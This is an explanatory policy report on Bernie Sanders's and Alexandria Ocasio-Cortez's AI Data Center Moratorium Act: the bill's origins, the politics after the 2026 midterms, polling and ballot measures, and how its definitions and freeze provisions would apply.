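# Bernie Sanders's call for a nationwide moratorium on data centers

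## Data centers and the origin of the moratorium bill

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is a congressional bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced it in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in June. The proposal drew new attention after 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress and Sanders called for an immediate halt.

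An environmental group proposed a national halt to data centers in October 2025, mainly because of their water and electricity use. Sanders took up the idea that December, but his main concern was AI. The bill includes both sets of reasons, which don't always support the same policies.

### Data centers and megawatts

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data center most simply as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. It typically contains servers (the computers that do the processing), data storage and network equipment, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Data centers handled email, banking and airline bookings long before the current AI boom.

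An AI data center uses much more power per square foot than an ordinary one. To train a large AI model, engineers split one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they pack the chips close together in tall cabinets, called racks, to keep the connections short. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. Fans can cool an ordinary rack but struggle with a dense one, so operators pipe liquid to the individual chips or submerge the hardware in it. Sanders's bill treats dense racks and liquid cooling as marks of an AI site, and sets the threshold for a dense rack at 20 kilowatts.

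Engineers describe the size of a data center by the most power it can draw at once, usually in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt. Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) equates 300 terawatt-hours a year with the electricity use of 28 million American households. That is an average of about 1.2 kilowatts per household, so one megawatt of constant demand equals the average use of roughly 800 households. A 20-kilowatt rack uses as much power as 16 homes.

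A typical AI-focused data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Associated Press story *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). By the same arithmetic, that is about 120 MW. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech on the Senate floor, Sanders (2026) said that a site Meta is building in Louisiana will use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes, which converts to around 1,500 MW. These conversions are rough because a site doesn't always run at its maximum and household use varies through the day.

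US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was 4.4% of US electricity, equivalent to a constant draw of about 20 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that the share will reach 11.8% by 2030 in its central estimate, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The previous edition projected 6.7% to 12.0% for 2028.

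### Two kinds of moratorium

A moratorium is a legal halt to an activity. Some moratoriums have an end date. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues for a national moratorium with an end date. Elsewhere, the institute lists a call by three Indigenous groups for a three-year halt on tribal lands. Other moratoriums last until stated conditions are met.

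A three-year halt ends unless its supporters win another vote to extend it, while a conditional halt continues unless its opponents win a vote to end it.

The freeze in Sanders's bill would last until Congress enacted laws with specified content and one of those laws expressly ended it. Sanders's office called this a "reasonable pause", and Ocasio-Cortez's office called it a "temporary prohibition". The freeze would be temporary only if Congress passed those laws, and the sponsors' central complaint is that Congress has failed to act on AI.

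### The environmental campaign of 2025

Food & Water Watch, a national environmental organization, adopted a position on 23 October 2025 calling for a full national halt to the approval and construction of large data centers. It believed it was the first national organization to do so. It cited scarce water, rising utility bills and new fossil-fuel plants. It estimated that by 2028, data centers supporting AI could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. The group mentioned AI, alongside cryptocurrency, as a source of demand for electricity and water, and did not address whether AI itself was dangerous.

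Mitch Jones, who directs the group's policy and litigation work, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that others mostly dismissed the proposal out of hand at first. But on 8 December about 230 organizations sent Congress a joint letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth signed, as did many small local groups, including Don't Waste Arizona and 100 Grannies in Iowa. Davidson (2025) reported in E&E News's *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium* that the more centrist environmental organizations did not sign.

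Jones told Davidson that groups in direct contact with communities fighting data centers were much more willing to campaign together for a national halt than to keep fighting site by site. That preference makes sense because a developer who meets resistance in one place can move to another. The AI Now Institute cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. A new data center can also raise bills for every customer of the same utility, including those in towns that had no say.

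The December letter asked for a halt "until adequate regulations can be enacted", so it was already a conditional moratorium. It listed five harms. Four came from the sites themselves:

- their electricity consumption;
- their water consumption;
- their contribution to climate change, with 56% of their power coming from fossil fuels;
- higher electricity prices, which had risen 21.3% between 2021 and 2024, an increase the groups blamed largely on data centers.

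The fifth was job losses from AI. The groups cited an AI executive's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. They had therefore raised the second complaint before Sanders joined, but they listed it last.

Democrats in Congress responded coolly to the letter. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, dismissed the idea and told Davidson that the groups should campaign for an energy plan that let developers build more renewables. "We're growing, so we need more energy sources," Cantwell said. Two senators with strong environmental records were more receptive. Ed Markey of Massachusetts praised the advocacy without endorsing a halt, and Ron Wyden of Oregon said he would not endorse one yet. The campaign had mostly presented the moratorium as an energy issue, so all three senators responded to it as one.

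### Sanders changes the argument

On 16 December 2025, eight days after the letter, Sanders endorsed a national moratorium in a video on social media. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so and notes that he did not mention the climate effects of data centers.

In his video calling for a moratorium, Sanders spoke mainly about AI. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he argued that the richest people in the world were pushing the technology to replace workers and enrich themselves. He said that very few members of Congress were thinking about how people would live without jobs, and he worried about children who turn to AI for emotional support. At the end, he described data centers as "powering this unregulated sprint to develop and deploy AI", as quoted by WCBM (2025), a Baltimore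 radio station. He said a halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

Sanders had adopted a remedy that environmental groups such as Food & Water Watch proposed because of the harm data centers do, but he wanted to use it to slow AI development. Developers need data centers to house the computing capacity that trains and runs their models. His argument would hold even if every data center were silent, clean and cheap for its neighbors, but it assumes that a halt to construction would slow AI development enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the drawbacks.

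Over the next two months Sanders combined the two complaints. In a late December television interview, reported by WCBM, he added that data centers were raising electric bills in nearby communities. On 23 February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a moratorium there, Sanders said in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs. He called those "not the only reasons" and also cited the loss of tens of millions of jobs and the possibility that AI could escape human control. He said people had treated his proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier but no longer did.

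Two days later Sanders promised a bill in the Senate speech in which he described Meta's Louisiana site. Most of the speech was about work. Sanders cited a report by his own committee staff that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. He then cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship, and discussed researchers' fears of losing control of AI, before turning to the environment. The evidence varies a good deal in strength. The Stanford study measured a decline that had already occurred, while the 100 million figure is a projection, and many of the quotations are forecasts by executives with products to sell. Sanders acknowledged that industry leaders might be wrong "about this or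 that detail".

### The Senate and House bills

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, the day he and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. He was its only sponsor at introduction, and it went to the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with sixteen main findings on why Congress should act. Fifteen concern AI and the people who build it or warn about it, and only one, on Meta's site in Louisiana, is about a data center and its electricity. The local complaints reappear later, among the conditions for lifting the freeze.

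The findings also claim precedents for a pause, but these only partly match the bill's proposal. In the 2023 open letter that the bill quotes, more than 1,000 technologists and business leaders asked for a halt of at least six months to the training of the most powerful models, not to construction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom the findings also cite, supported slowing down only if other countries did too.

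Ocasio-Cortez's reasons were more concrete than Sanders's. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), she blamed the lack of federal law on AI for surveillance by Immigration and Customs Enforcement with the help of AI companies, sexually explicit deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills. At the press conference she said that people living near data centers had seen their bills rise by 267% in five years. She seems to have misread the figure, which Noor's Guardian report *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* attributed to a Bloomberg analysis of power costs in some regions with especially dense clusters of data centers. Household bills include much besides the cost of power.

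A reporter at the press conference asked why Congress shouldn't simply make the companies pay for or produce their own energy. Ocasio-Cortez replied that this would solve one part of the problem, and asked whether people would be happy if their electricity bills stayed flat while tens of millions lost their jobs. That is why the sponsors wanted one bill to address both electricity costs and job losses. But this makes the bill harder to support for a lawmaker who cares only about electricity costs, because the halt would continue after Congress had dealt with them.

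Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the bill, Daly reported. Cantwell had raised energy supply as an objection in December, but now that the sponsors' case was about AI, their Democratic critics focused on China. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that a moratorium "would be idiocy" and would let China move faster, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote: "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Sanders had already answered this objection in his February speech, saying that nobody should want to win a race to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. Some progressives had come to support a moratorium by then, including House Democrats Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, according to Noor.

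The campaign outside Congress kept growing, and on 11 June more than 520 organizations repeated the demand in a letter described in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On 24 June Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill, H.R. 9442, with nine Democratic cosponsors. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees.

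Ocasio-Cortez repeated her March statement word for word, but her office slightly changed its description of the bill. In March the sponsors said it would protect working families, privacy and "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced the last item with "long-term economic and social stability". The bill text she introduced in the House kept the original phrase.

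On the same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national AI data center moratorium at the opening of a subcommittee session. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) described him as the most powerful Democrat with authority over energy and the environment to back the policy. He was not an original cosponsor of the bill, and his reasons were close to those Food & Water Watch gave in October 2025. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he cited diesel generators, water, noise and the more than $9 billion that mid-Atlantic ratepayers had paid in a year for data centers' electricity. He wanted a halt until Congress found a way to protect air, water and power bills, and he did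 not mention lost jobs or the loss of human control over AI. Rules on pollution and on who pays for electricity could meet Pallone's conditions for ending a moratorium, but Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would keep construction frozen until Congress had also legislated on AI itself.

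## The calls made after the November 2026 election

Democrats won control of the Senate on 3 November 2026 and took the House by a landslide. Data centers had been a major issue in the campaign, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Within two weeks, Sanders, a group of House Democrats and one Republican senator had called for a national moratorium, though not all meant the same thing by it.

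Republicans hold both chambers until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Donald Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, remains president until January 2029.

### Sanders's posts

Within two days of the vote, Sanders was using X to call for a nationwide moratorium on data centers, as Lee (2026) reported in *"Stop the Data Centers"* for the South Korean outlet Newsway. In another post on 7 November, he wrote that a majority of Americans wanted a moratorium, so there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver" (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

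Sanders had reason to address his own side. In March, Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the bill outright. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that this was "a big strategic error". He worried that Vice President JD Vance might endorse a moratorium first, making any Democrat who followed look slow. Midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to take up the idea.

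The 7 November post makes a claim about public opinion and bases a demand on it. The demand is harder to meet than the post suggests, because although Democrats will control both chambers, Trump can veto what they pass, and Sanders has yet to win over much of the party.

### Josh Hawley's moratorium

Part of Carlson's scenario came true four days after that post, on 11 November, when Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, as Merino reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (2026). He made the call in four words of a post on X listing what Senate Republicans should do with their last six weeks in the majority. The other items were unrelated to data centers and included cutting off funds for Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and paying for rural hospitals.

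A spokesperson then told Merino that the halt would end once Congress had passed a "bill of rights" that guaranteed taxpayers "no rate increases". The spokesperson presumably meant ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated prices, and only increases caused by data centers. Read literally, the condition would be nearly impossible to meet, because electricity rates also rise with fuel prices, storm damage and the cost of replacing old lines.

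On the narrower reading, Congress could end Hawley's moratorium by passing one law on who pays for data centers' electricity. Hawley had cosponsored a bill on that subject in February, the GRID Act, with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Hawley's position is therefore much closer to Frank Pallone's, which was also about power bills and local harms, than to Sanders's.

Hawley did not make rules on AI a condition for restarting construction, though he worries about AI itself. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and he asked experts at a Senate hearing who would be liable "when AI goes rogue".

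Newsweek went looking for senators who might join him and mostly found people who wanted something smaller:

- Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums.
- Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium in August after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data center. He would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and don't involve non-disclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. In practice that is a demanding permit standard.
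- Blumenthal favored stricter controls but had not publicly called for a total moratorium.
- Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had sponsored a bill on data centers' power costs, which Senate Democrats blocked. He lost his seat on 3 November.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told the magazine that Hawley had found a real problem, since AI companies shouldn't pass infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers. But Hasan called a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response", and warned against confusing a coalition that demands accountability with one that is ready to stop construction. That distinction fits the senators on Newsweek's list, who could probably agree on a bill about electricity costs, though only Sanders and Hawley had asked for a national halt.

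### The press conference of 17 November

The House Democrats made their call the following Tuesday at a press conference that Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol. Sitting members, members-elect and advocates asked Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, one of the bill's original cosponsors, said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand a nationwide moratorium. He said "alarm bells are flashing" about AI and that the president and the White House were "asleep at the switch". McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for bringing most bills to the House floor, so his support could matter more than an ordinary cosponsor's.

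Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about the data centers themselves, which she said were "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water" when energy prices in places like Maine were already "sky high". Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that oversees the Interior Department's funding. Her remarks, as quoted by the Times Republican, would support Pallone's or Hawley's moratorium as well as they support the Sanders bill. Speakers at the same event were still split between the two sets of reasons for a moratorium, a split that goes back to December 2025.

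Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call. Neither can vote or sponsor a bill before January. The current bill will have expired by then, as unfinished bills do at the end of each Congress, so their support would be for a new version. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has served in the House since January 2025, although some accounts of the post-election calls describe her as a newly elected supporter.

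Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to introduce a similar proposal in the new Congress. He said it was "unclear how much steam it will gain" (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026).

### Data centers in the campaigns

By December, some people were treating the election as an instruction from voters. Common Dreams' *Data Center Opposition Helped Democrats Win* (2026), an opinion article, told Democratic legislators that they had an "anti-data center mandate" and urged them to use it to regulate public health, environmental protection, clean energy, transmission lines and zoning. Those measures are very different from freezing construction until Congress has legislated on AI, so even if there was a mandate, it may not have been for a moratorium.

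Decent evidence suggests that opposing data centers did not hurt Democrats. Democrats with hard-line positions on the issue won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers and had long had Republican governors, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after making data centers a central theme and calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) goes further and says the issue contributed to the party's victory.

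It is hard to show that voters were choosing a moratorium. Even in Texas, which looks like the best case, both candidates for governor offered one. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won, had promised an immediate moratorium. Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent, had announced his own moratorium on project approvals in September, as Hawking recounts in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026). Hinojosa's campaign called Abbott's version "a scam" that he would probably lift after the election, but the result doesn't show whether voters distrusted his promise or rejected him for other reasons. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers also backed a moratorium and lost his race for the Senate.

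Newsweek's own analysis, which Edwards cites, found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. Party could explain this pattern, because most of the incumbents who lose in a Democratic landslide are Republicans, and Republicans were also less inclined to restrict data centers. Isolating the effect of the issue would require comparing Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on it.

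The most systematic record of what the winners had promised comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its researchers looked up the publicly documented positions of 950 Democratic and Republican candidates in 470 congressional races. Two days after the election, Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, sorted the 393 winners known by then:

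| Position on data centers | Winners | Share of 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium at federal, state or local level | 61 | 16% |
| Regulation or conditional development | 246 | 63% |
| Neither of these | 86 | 22% |

A candidate could be counted among the 61 winners in the first row by supporting a moratorium in just one state or county, so the row doesn't show how many support Sanders's bill. A politician with Marshall's views on local moratoriums could be counted alongside Ocasio-Cortez. At most 61 of these winners had publicly backed a national halt, and the true number is probably a good deal lower.

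The count may understate support in other respects. It leaves out 77 races that were still undecided and every senator whose seat was not up for election, including Sanders and Hawley. It also relies on public statements, and some candidates who would vote for a halt may never have been asked about one.

Among winning Democrats, 23% had backed some kind of ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of winning Republicans. More than three-quarters of the Democrats who won had not publicly supported a moratorium at any level of government, so when Sanders says that Democrats must deliver one, he is asking most of them for something they didn't campaign on. Nearly 80% of all the winners, however, supported regulation or something stricter, and governors were even more willing to restrict development.

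Policy specialists who spoke to Edwards expected the new majorities to favor regulation too. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia thought Democrats would try to stop utilities from shifting data centers' costs onto other customers, strengthen environmental rules and require more openness about how officials approve projects. Tim Profeta of Duke University said a pause by new Democratic leaders would not be surprising, but he expected them to look for ways to let responsible development go ahead. The measures Bridges expected cover most of what Pallone and Hawley wanted but do not address Sanders's main concerns, lost jobs and the loss of human control over AI.

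### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided directly on 41 local data center measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45 measures, with that side winning all but one. Counts can differ because deciding which measures are about data centers takes judgment.

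The measures were concentrated in Ohio, which had 21, and Illinois, which had seven. Together, the two states made up more than two-thirds of CNBC's total. The measures also varied a lot in strength. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), the Ohio communities of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in the same state banned only data centers that use more than 25 MW, roughly the average demand of 20,000 households. A small data center could still open in those four communities, but a typical AI-focused one, which uses about 120 MW, could not.

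In Illinois, some communities backed a moratorium on large data centers and others backed milder restrictions. Elsewhere in the state, voters rejected advisory questions, which have no legal force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of these votes, also includes zoning referendums on particular sites, agreements with particular developers, and rules that would require a public vote before a project could go ahead. To add up the results, Redbud classes every possible answer as "Restrict" or "Allow", so a town that refuses to rezone one site counts the same as a town that bans the industry.

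The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people ten miles from Fargo. About 75% of voters there rejected limits on large industrial developments such as data centers, according to the Fortune report quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). A national moratorium would block new data centers in Harwood even though its voters had just declined to limit them.

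The 40-to-1 record is too lopsided for disputes about wording to reverse. In communities that voted on data centers, most voters wanted fewer of them or tighter limits. But these communities are not a random sample of the country. A question usually gets onto a local ballot because a developer has proposed a data center nearby or residents fear a proposal is coming.

The voters were also deciding about their own communities. Someone who votes to keep a data center out of Piqua may want Congress to stop construction everywhere, or may be happy for the developer to build in the next county. Food & Water Watch's objection to fighting site by site is a fair argument for a national policy, but these voters still have to be persuaded, since nobody asked them about a national policy on 3 November.

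### Opinion polls

In August, Sanders also presented a poll about nearby data centers as agreement with his nationwide moratorium. The national survey, which Embold Research conducted for Heatmap Pro, found that 75% of Americans opposed a new data center near where they live, and more than six in ten said they would strongly oppose one. Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026) put his claim in its headline as "Today 75% of Americans Agree".

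Opposing a data center nearby is different from supporting a national halt. Many people would object to an airport or a prison at the end of their street without wanting the country to stop building them. The survey shows that opposition is broad and intense, which helps explain the ballot results, but it doesn't show how many of those opponents would support a national halt. The share could be anywhere from a minority to nearly all of them.

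A February poll by Marquette Law School found that 70% of people in Wisconsin, and 85% of the state's Democrats, thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*. The question was about data centers in general, so it avoids the problem with questions about a nearby site. But the result doesn't show how many people want a moratorium, because a person can believe that an industry does more harm than good and still prefer to tax it or make it pay for its own power lines.

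A Bowling Green State University poll from October comes closest to Sanders's claim. Trapnell reports that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. This poll asked about a halt itself, and the majority was nearly as large as the one in the Heatmap survey, so it is believable that most Americans would support some kind of moratorium. But Ohio is only one state, and an unusual one on this subject. It has more than 200 data centers in operation, it had half of the country's ballot measures on the subject, and a Senate candidate was campaigning on the issue there at the time.

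People who hear the word "temporary" probably imagine a pause of a year or two, but the freeze in the Sanders bill would last until Congress had legislated on AI. A proper test of the 7 November post would ask a national sample about a freeze with that condition, mention the main arguments on each side, and offer regulation without a halt as an alternative. Most of the winning candidates chose regulation without a halt, and some of the 71% in Ohio might well choose it too.

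## Which sites the bill covers and what work must stop

Section 3 of the Moratorium Act defines which sites count as AI data centers and what work on them must stop. The freeze, which has no end date, matters most to companies with a site planned or half built.

### The definition of an AI data center

The U.S. Senate text defines an AI data center as buildings, equipment and other stationary items, including server racks, on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". One company, or several under common control, must own or operate them all. A landlord who rents space to dozens of tenants still owns a single site, so the bill counts the whole site's load rather than each tenant's share.

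A site that meets those conditions is an AI data center if it passes either of two tests:

- The use test covers sites where companies develop or operate AI models "at scale". It has no minimum size.
- The size-and-design test covers sites that can draw more than 20 MW and that also have either liquid cooling or dense racks, of 20 kilowatts or more.

The size-and-design test applies regardless of what the computers do. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would count if it could draw more than 20 MW, and so would a Bitcoin mine of that size that kept its machines in tanks of coolant. Such a test is easy to apply because an inspector can see pipes and check a power rating, but can't tell by looking what software a customer runs.

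Some of the bill's wording is broader than it first appears. A site rated for 25 MW is over the threshold even if it has never drawn more than 15 MW. Read literally, "a single server rack" means that one position able to take 20 kilowatts would be enough to meet the rack requirement, even in a building with thousands of ordinary racks. "Otherwise connected" could cause more trouble, because fiber-optic cable connects nearly every data center to others, and a literal reading could merge all of a company's sites into one. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, so they would probably limit "otherwise connected" to sites with a close physical link, such as a private road or a shared power supply.

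### Four examples

The table applies the two tests to four invented sites.

| Site | Use test | Size-and-design test | Does the freeze apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW campus with liquid cooling | Passes if it runs AI at scale | Passes | Yes |
| 30 MW cloud site with air cooling and 8-kilowatt racks | Passes only if customers run AI at scale | Fails | Only if customers run AI at scale |
| 12 MW site serving a large AI model | Probably passes | Fails | Probably |
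| Two adjoining 15 MW halls with one owner | Depends on their use | Passes if they have dense racks or liquid cooling | If they pass either test |

The bill would cover a 120 MW campus, which is about the size of a typical AI-focused data center, even if its owner moved all the AI work elsewhere. The site's power and cooling are enough to bring it under the bill.

The 30 MW cloud site is over 20 MW but has neither of the design features. Its owner could keep building as long as the racks could not take 20 kilowatts each and customers did not use the site for AI at scale. The second condition would be hard for a cloud company to guarantee, because its customers choose what to run and can change it later.

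The 12 MW site is too small for the size-and-design test, but "operation" of a model includes running a finished one to answer users' questions. If the model has millions of users, it would be hard to argue that the site doesn't operate AI at scale. Moratoriums based only on power wouldn't cover this site. New York's executive order pauses some environmental permits for data centers above 50 MW, and the bill the state legislature had passed set the threshold at 20 MW, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

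The bill treats the two 15 MW halls as a single 30 MW site because they adjoin and have one owner. If unrelated companies owned and operated the halls, each would be under the threshold. Without the rules on land and ownership, a developer could build a campus of any size in pieces of 19 MW.

A summary that gives only the 20 MW figure therefore wrongly includes the cloud site, an ordinary data center that the bill would leave alone, and omits the 12 MW site, which the bill would probably freeze.

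The freeze applies only to AI data centers, so a bank could still build a 5 MW site for its own records. Other summaries are too broad. S&P Global (2026), a financial information company, wrote that the bill "would halt new data center developments countrywide". The sponsors encouraged that reading with an official title that refers to "new data centers" in general.

### Projects under construction

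Under section 3, construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law. The word "proceed" extends the moratorium to projects already under way, and the bill has no exemption for companies that hold permits or have poured concrete.

The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), is less clear on this point. It describes a moratorium on "all new AI data center projects", which could mean projects that have yet to start. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted the summary's sentence as the text of the legislation, but it does not appear in the bill.

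Local moratoriums usually pause applications or permits. DeKalb County in Georgia stopped accepting and deciding applications for 100 days, and Ypsilanti in Michigan stopped issuing permits for 60, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. The Moratorium Act would halt only physical work, so a developer could still prepare for the end of the freeze by buying land, applying for permits and signing contracts for power.

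The conflict is sharpest over projects already under way. On 3 November, voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers above 25 MW while the real estate developer Prologis was building a 250 MW one there. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban could not apply to a project that had its permits and on which it had spent more than $42 million. The planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a similar dispute by judging a project under the rules in force when the developers applied. Maine has also had a dispute over a project under way.

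Prologis relies on Ohio's law of vested rights, which protects a developer who has received valid permits and spent heavily because of them. That law would give Prologis little protection against the Moratorium Act, because a federal statute overrides conflicting state law. The act, if passed, would require Prologis to stop work at Trenton if the site met the federal definition, which a site of that size probably would.

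The freeze would not shut down data centers that are already running, but it might prevent a nearly finished one from being completed. Because the definition includes equipment and server racks, installing racks in a completed building probably counts as construction. The definition would also cover on-site generators under the same ownership, but not a substation owned by the local utility.

The use test also has a gap, because it covers sites that companies "are" using for AI, and a half-built site is not yet in use. A judge would probably look at the intended use, since otherwise the test would hardly ever apply to new construction. But the developer of a small site could argue that an unfinished building falls outside the test, or could say that the building was for ordinary cloud services and bring in AI customers after it opened.

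### The meaning of "at scale" and "upgrading"

The bill defines neither term. "At scale" could refer to the number of users, the number of chips, the amount of computation or the amount of electricity. The phrase clearly covers a company that trains a leading model and probably excludes a hospital that runs X-ray-reading software on a few servers. It is unclear whether it covers universities, banks and small AI companies.

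The meaning of "upgrading" matters even more, because it determines whether companies could keep adding compute in their existing buildings. Replacing AI chips with faster ones is an upgrade in ordinary English. That reading also fits the sponsors' aim, since a freeze that allowed unlimited new chips would slow AI development much less.

The rest of the text weighs against that reading. The heading of section 3 mentions only "new" data centers, and the definition covers "stationary items", a term that fits racks and cooling pipes better than parts a technician can pull out by hand. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office described the bill as stopping the "expansion" of existing data centers, and a company can replace its chips without expanding a data center.

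A court would probably allow a company to replace a broken chip with the same model, since that is a repair. Refitting a whole hall with a new generation of chips would be much harder to defend, especially if it also needed new power and cooling equipment. Many cases would fall between those two, and the bill does not expressly authorize any agency to write rules that would settle them. A company could install new software, such as a better AI model, on its existing machines without altering the building.

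The freeze on upgrades also has a drawback for people who live near data centers, because it has no exception for work that would reduce a site's noise, pollution or water use. An operator who wanted to replace diesel generators or install cooling that used less water might have to wait until Congress had passed laws on AI products and jobs. That is an odd result for a bill that lists pollution among its concerns. The sponsors could fix it by adding a one-sentence exception.

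The House text doesn't resolve any of this, because its sections 3 and 4 match the Senate's word for word. Its findings even repeat the March estimate of Elon Musk's wealth "as of the date of introduction", although Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill three months later. In both versions, a drafting slip leaves "AI data center" undefined in section 4, which covers exports of computing hardware, because the definition applies only to section 3.

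### Quarterly reports and inspections

The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress every quarter on each AI data center and to publish the reports online. This is the only part of section 3 that would affect an existing site whose owner wasn't building or upgrading anything. For every site, the report would have to include:

- water and energy use, and the infrastructure the site needs;
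- greenhouse gas emissions, with air quality readings from the edge of the property;
- wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise;
- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs;
- the financial vehicles behind the site's operation;
- agreements on land, with utilities and with governments;
- a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies.

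Much of this would be new to the public because developers often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, and residents may not learn who is behind a project or what the local government has promised. The bill has no exemption for confidential business information, so companies would probably dispute how much of a contract the department could publish.

A data center that has already received a tax break can't truthfully certify that it hasn't, and the bill attaches no consequence to a missing subsidy certification. The department could presumably report that the site hadn't provided one, so readers would at least know which sites had taken public money.

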